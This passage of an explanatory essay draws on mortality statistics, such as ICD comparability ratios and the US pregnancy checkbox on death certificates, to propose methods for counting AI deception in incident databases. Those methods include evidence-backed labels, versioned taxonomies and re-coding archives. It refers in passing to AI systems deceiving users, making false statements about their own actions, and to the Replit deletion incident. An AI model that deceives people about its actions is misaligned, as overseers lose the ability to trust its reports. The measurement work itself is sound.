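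A ratio can also go out of date. Under ICD-9, coders put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, and doctors used such terms more often after 1996. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the Alzheimer's ratio would have been at least 1.69 if calculated from 1998 deaths, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 if calculated from 1999 deaths. A ratio for AI incidents might go out of date within a year, since even the ratio for a slow disease can change this much in three.

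Rare causes were the hardest to link. The coding software rejected about a fifth of the 1996 records, including many with rare causes or maternal deaths, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of the rejected records by hand. Anderson and colleagues therefore published no ratios for the causes their file covered poorly. Deception would probably be a rare category too, so staff at an AI incident database should expect to code those records by hand.

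### Linking two counts of deception

Suppose an AI incident database changes its definition of deception. Its editors code all the records from the last year of the old definition under both definitions, and the next year's records under the new one only.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 40 |
| Year 2 | Not coded | 60 |

The comparability ratio is 40 / 8 = 5. Under the same rules, the count rose 1.5-fold, from 40 to 60, and with numbers this small even that could just about be chance. Comparing the two published figures, 8 and 60, would give a misleading 7.5-fold rise because they were counted under different rules.

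The editors need the ratio for earlier years that nobody has re-coded. They can compare these two years directly because they have coded both under the new rules. If the old rules found 4 deceptions in the year before these two, the estimate under the new rules is 4 × 5 = 20. But the ratio comes from only 8 old cases. If those 8 are all among the 40, the old rules caught a fifth of what the new rules catch, with a plausible range of about 9% to 36%. The ratio could then be from about 3 to 11, and the estimate from about 11 to 44.

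A single ratio may also be wrong for particular kinds of system. CDC warns against applying the national ratios to separate age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes differs between them. The mix of failures probably differs at least as much between coding agents and companion chatbots, so a database whose incidents shift from chatbots to agents could need a different overall ratio every year.

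If the old form had no deception category, the old count is zero and the ratio fails, as the correction formulas did. Anderson and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Pancreatic cancer had no line in the shortened list of causes that the US published under ICD-9, but it had an ICD-9 code, so they could go back and count the deaths. An AI database without such a detailed code would have to go back to the text of its reports.

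A ratio of 5 also doesn't mean the new rules are better, because it only converts one count into another. It would be just as large if most of the 32 extra cases were mistakes.

### The pregnancy checkbox

WHO defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy produced or made worse, excluding accidents. Certifiers often failed to mention the pregnancy, and early studies found that as many as half of American maternal deaths could not be identified from the written causes, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). The standard death certificate therefore gained a checkbox in 2003, with options for pregnant at death, pregnant within 42 days of death, pregnant within a year of death, not pregnant and unknown.

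*Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* (MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq, 2020) describes how coders used the pregnancy checkbox. If the box showed a pregnancy within the past year and the woman had died of natural causes, coders automatically classed the death as maternal, or as "late maternal" if the pregnancy had ended more than 42 days earlier. They did this whether or not the pregnancy had anything to do with the death, so a box ticked by mistake could cause a death from lung cancer to be counted as maternal.

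The recorded maternal death rate in Texas rose sharply between 2010 and 2012. For *Identifying Maternal Deaths in Texas Using an Enhanced Method, 2012*, Baeva, Saxton and colleagues (2018) checked all 147 deaths that had a maternal code in 2012. They matched the women's names to records of births and fetal deaths, then requested medical and autopsy records for the women without a match.

| What the records showed | Deaths |
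|---|---|
| Pregnant at death or within the previous 42 days | 47 |
| Pregnancy ended more than 42 days before death | 11 |
| No evidence of pregnancy | 74 |
| Too little information | 15 |

Matching the remaining women who had died that year to birth records also revealed 9 maternal deaths that the codes had missed. The confirmed total was 56, or 14.6 per 100,000 births, compared with 38.4 based on the codes. Counting all 15 unclear cases would raise the rate to only 18.6.

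A badly designed form may explain many of the errors. In the Texas computer system's drop-down list, "pregnant at the time of death" was just below "not pregnant within the past year". Certifiers chose the pregnant option for 56 of the 74 women with no evidence of pregnancy. Many certifiers were probably new to the system, because the share of certificates filed electronically had risen from 63% to 91% in two years. Baeva and colleagues recommended a separate button for each option.

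The codes still had a specificity of 99.0%. That figure implies that about 10,000 other women and girls aged 10 to 54 died in Texas that year, so an error rate of 1% was enough to produce about 100 unconfirmed maternal deaths. Errors mattered most in groups where true cases were rarest. Among women aged 35 or over, Baeva and colleagues confirmed only 13 of the 78 deaths coded as maternal.

The national figures have the same pattern. Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020), in *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*, coded deaths from 2015 and 2016 with and without the checkbox. They counted 1,527 maternal deaths with it and 498 without it, a ratio of 3.07. The ratio was 2.15 for women under 25 and 14.14 for those aged 40 to 54. Without the checkbox, the maternal death rate would have been 8.7 per 100,000 births in both years, almost the same as the 8.9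 recorded in 2002.

States also adopted the box at different times between 2003 and 2017, so the national count rose gradually, as it might in a real epidemic. NCHS published no official rate after the one for 2007 until every state had the new certificate, and resumed with the 2018 data (Hoyert and Miniño, 2020, *Maternal mortality in the United States*).

By then NCHS had changed the coding rule. More than half of the checkbox errors involved women over 45, so for women aged 45 or over, a ticked box now counts only if the certifier also mentions a pregnancy-related condition among the causes of death. That requirement previously started at age 55, according to NCHS's *Implementation of New Coding Methods*.

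Since 2023, NCHS has also had states verify ticked checkboxes, partly by contacting the certifiers. NCHS's *Maternal Mortality Data* reports that about 26% of the records states could verify in 2024 contained checkbox errors. Many of these records were for older women and would have been corrected by the 2018 rule anyway, but a substantial number were for younger women. After these corrections, the maternal mortality rate for 2024 was 17.9 per 100,000 births, based on 649 deaths (Hoyert 2026, *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024*).

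Researchers still disagree about the true rate of maternal mortality. NYU Langone Health describes a study that attributes much of the recorded 144% rise between 1999 and 2021 to the box and finds that maternal mortality was essentially stable. But the count without the box is probably too low. If the written causes of death still missed half of maternal deaths in 2015 and 2016, the true rate was about 17, close to today's official figure. The box added both false cases and real ones that would have been missed, and the total alone doesn't show how many of each.

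### A "did the model deceive?" box

An AI company could repeat this mistake. Suppose it adds a "did the model deceive?" box to its incident form, and staff tick it as accurately as the Texas codes identified maternal deaths, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99%. If 50 of 10,000 tickets involve real deception, staff would tick the box for 42 of those and for about 100 ordinary bugs. The company would report about 142 deceptions, of which about 7 in 10 would be false.

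Real error rates could be higher. A certifier can often find out whether a woman was pregnant, but an engineer with a failed test run may have no way to tell whether the model deceived anyone. Headlines about lying AI could make engineers more likely to tick the box, while SB 53 could make them less likely to, because a tick may raise the question of whether the company must report the incident under the law's deception clause.

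The most important safeguard is to require written evidence as well as a tick before applying the label. Staff should record the false statement, who received it and what the logs show, much as certifiers must now support a ticked pregnancy box for an older woman with a written cause. This rule should be strictest for systems with little opportunity to deceive, such as a chatbot that answers one question at a time and cannot run commands, because most ticks for such systems are likely to be errors, as with women over 45.

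One of the factual fields suggested earlier, such as whether the system made a false statement about its own actions, would be safer than a question about deception. The answers should be separate buttons, with "Not checked" as the default so that someone who clicks through carelessly doesn't record a finding.

Companies should check unticked tickets as well as ticked ones. The 9 missed deaths in Texas were found only because Baeva and colleagues matched the names of women without a maternal code. Staff at an AI company could search the unticked tickets for key phrases and read a random sample of those the search doesn't return.

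If several companies adopt the box in different years, their combined count can also rise when nothing about the models has changed. Suppose ten companies each record 4 deceptions a year on the old form and 12 on the new one, and two of them switch each year. Their combined total will climb from 40 to 120 over five years. Publishing each company's adoption date, and its count with and without the box for the first few years, would show that the rise came from the new form.

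### Records that someone can code again

MacDorman and colleagues could test the maternal codes because the death records included the certifiers' own words. Two epidemiologists re-read the records of 1,691 deaths from 2016 and 2017 that had maternal codes. Only 597 (35.3%) mentioned pregnancy in the text and were still classified as maternal deaths. The epidemiologists reclassified 208 of the others as cancer deaths. They also found 18 deaths with non-maternal codes whose certificates described a maternal cause. A missing mention doesn't prove that a woman wasn't pregnant, but it shows that her maternal code relied on the pregnancy checkbox.

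Coders had also given vague codes to 735 of the 1,691 deaths, and the epidemiologists found a more specific cause in the certificates' text for 94% of them.

An AI database should therefore keep the full text of every report, not only a summary and a label. News pages disappear, so the database needs its own copies. Companies should keep the logs, the instructions the agent received and any changes to its permissions. These records are harder to keep than death certificates. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that current AI agents' memory systems may not support tracing what happened. A company could keep full logs for serious incidents and a random sample of minor ones, with names removed, though removing names does not always protect users.

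Each label should include its date, the version of the taxonomy and the identity of the coder, with the exact version if the coder is a language model. The tool that Mylius described in 2025 called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the coder could change while the categories stayed the same. Old labels should stay in the database beside new ones so that readers can reproduce earlier totals. Keeping versions also makes errors easier to correct. Faulty tables in the American coding software assigned some deaths from tuberculosis and viral hepatitis to the wrong codes in 1999, and statisticians could correct them because they knew which program had assigned the codes.

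Allowing several labels per incident would make new categories much less disruptive. If the Replit deletion can have only one label, moving it to "deception" lowers the count for "lack of capability" and disrupts both trends. If it can have two, it keeps its old label and also gets the new one. But the category counts would no longer add up to the number of incidents, so the database would have to publish that number separately.

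### Re-coding the archive

Language models make it practical to re-code the whole archive whenever the rules change, which mortality statisticians have rarely been able to do. Mylius gives this as a main reason for automating classification, since re-coding can also bring together collections that used different taxonomies. A database that re-coded every year's records under the new rules would not need a comparability ratio for its own totals.

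The comparison would still need to separate the effect of new rules from the effect of a new coding model. Suppose the old model with the old rules classified 8 incidents as deception, and a newer model with the new rules classifies 40. The editors should also run the newer model with the old rules. If it classifies 14 incidents as deception, the change of model multiplied the count by 1.75 and the change of rules multiplied it by about 2.9. Anderson and colleagues took a similar precaution by using the same list of causes for both versions of the ICD, so that a change in the list would not distort their ratios.

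Re-coding can't recover what the original reports left out. A journalist in 2021 who thought of a false answer as a glitch probably didn't record whether it helped the system finish its task. Recent reports are more likely to include that detail, so even a perfect classifier would find more deception in recent years. A newer model may also have been trained on later coverage of a famous incident and use facts that aren't in the file. To check for both problems, people should hand-code a random sample from each year, note how often the text had too little detail to decide, and compare their labels with the model's.

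### When to add a category, and when to leave it alone

A growing number of incidents under "other" can show that a taxonomy needs revising, but the AI Incident Database's classifier hardly ever uses "other", so this signal would probably fail there and the editors would need to watch the broad categories as well. They could review the taxonomy when, for example, more than 5% of a year's incidents are filed under "other" or given a low-confidence label, or when ten incidents under one broad label share a behaviour that no category describes. These thresholds are arbitrary, but choosing them in advance would stop editors from adding a category because of one exciting story.

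The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets rules for which taxonomies the database hosts. It favours groups that will maintain their scheme, clarify ambiguous categories and keep applying them to new incidents, which is sensible given that CSET stopped its labelling in 2024. It also calls for a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a mapping to other major taxonomies. Both would help anyone linking old and new counts. Categories must describe incidents without blaming anyone, so "false statement about its own actions" would fit better than "lied to the user".

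The policy does not require version numbers, or require a sample to be coded under both the old and new rules when a taxonomy changes. Mylius described the MIT scheme as having 23 subdomains in 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues count 24 in 2026. Readers who compare subdomain totals from different dates already need to know which version produced them.

The main objection to constantly revising categories is that counts can no longer be compared over time. Sidhu and colleagues, who also warn about outdated taxonomies, list this as an open problem. Maternal death figures support the objection. The US went a decade without an official rate, and NCHS still advises against comparing rates from before and after the pregnancy checkbox was added to death certificates.

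Trends can also be unreliable when the rules stay the same. Under unchanged ICD-9 rules, recorded Alzheimer's deaths rose by only 6% from 1996 to 1998, because doctors were increasingly using terms that coders had to put under presenile dementia. The two categories combined rose by 15%. The same could happen with a fixed AI taxonomy if reporters switch from writing "malfunction" to writing "the agent lied", or the reverse.

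A reasonable compromise is to revise on a schedule, perhaps once a year, and to use provisional categories in between, as WHO did for COVID-19. Editors could tag possible deceptions with a provisional code immediately, leave the main label in place, and decide at the next revision whether to keep the category. They could also hold a short list of broad groups constant for much longer. *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* follows 56 causes through several versions of the ICD in this way, and treats a sudden jump at a change of version as a sign that the codes were badly matched. For AI incidents, the broad groups could simply be harm by a person using AI, harm by an AI system without an attacker, and unclear. Editors could then add or remove subcategories of deception every year without changing the totals for the broad groups.
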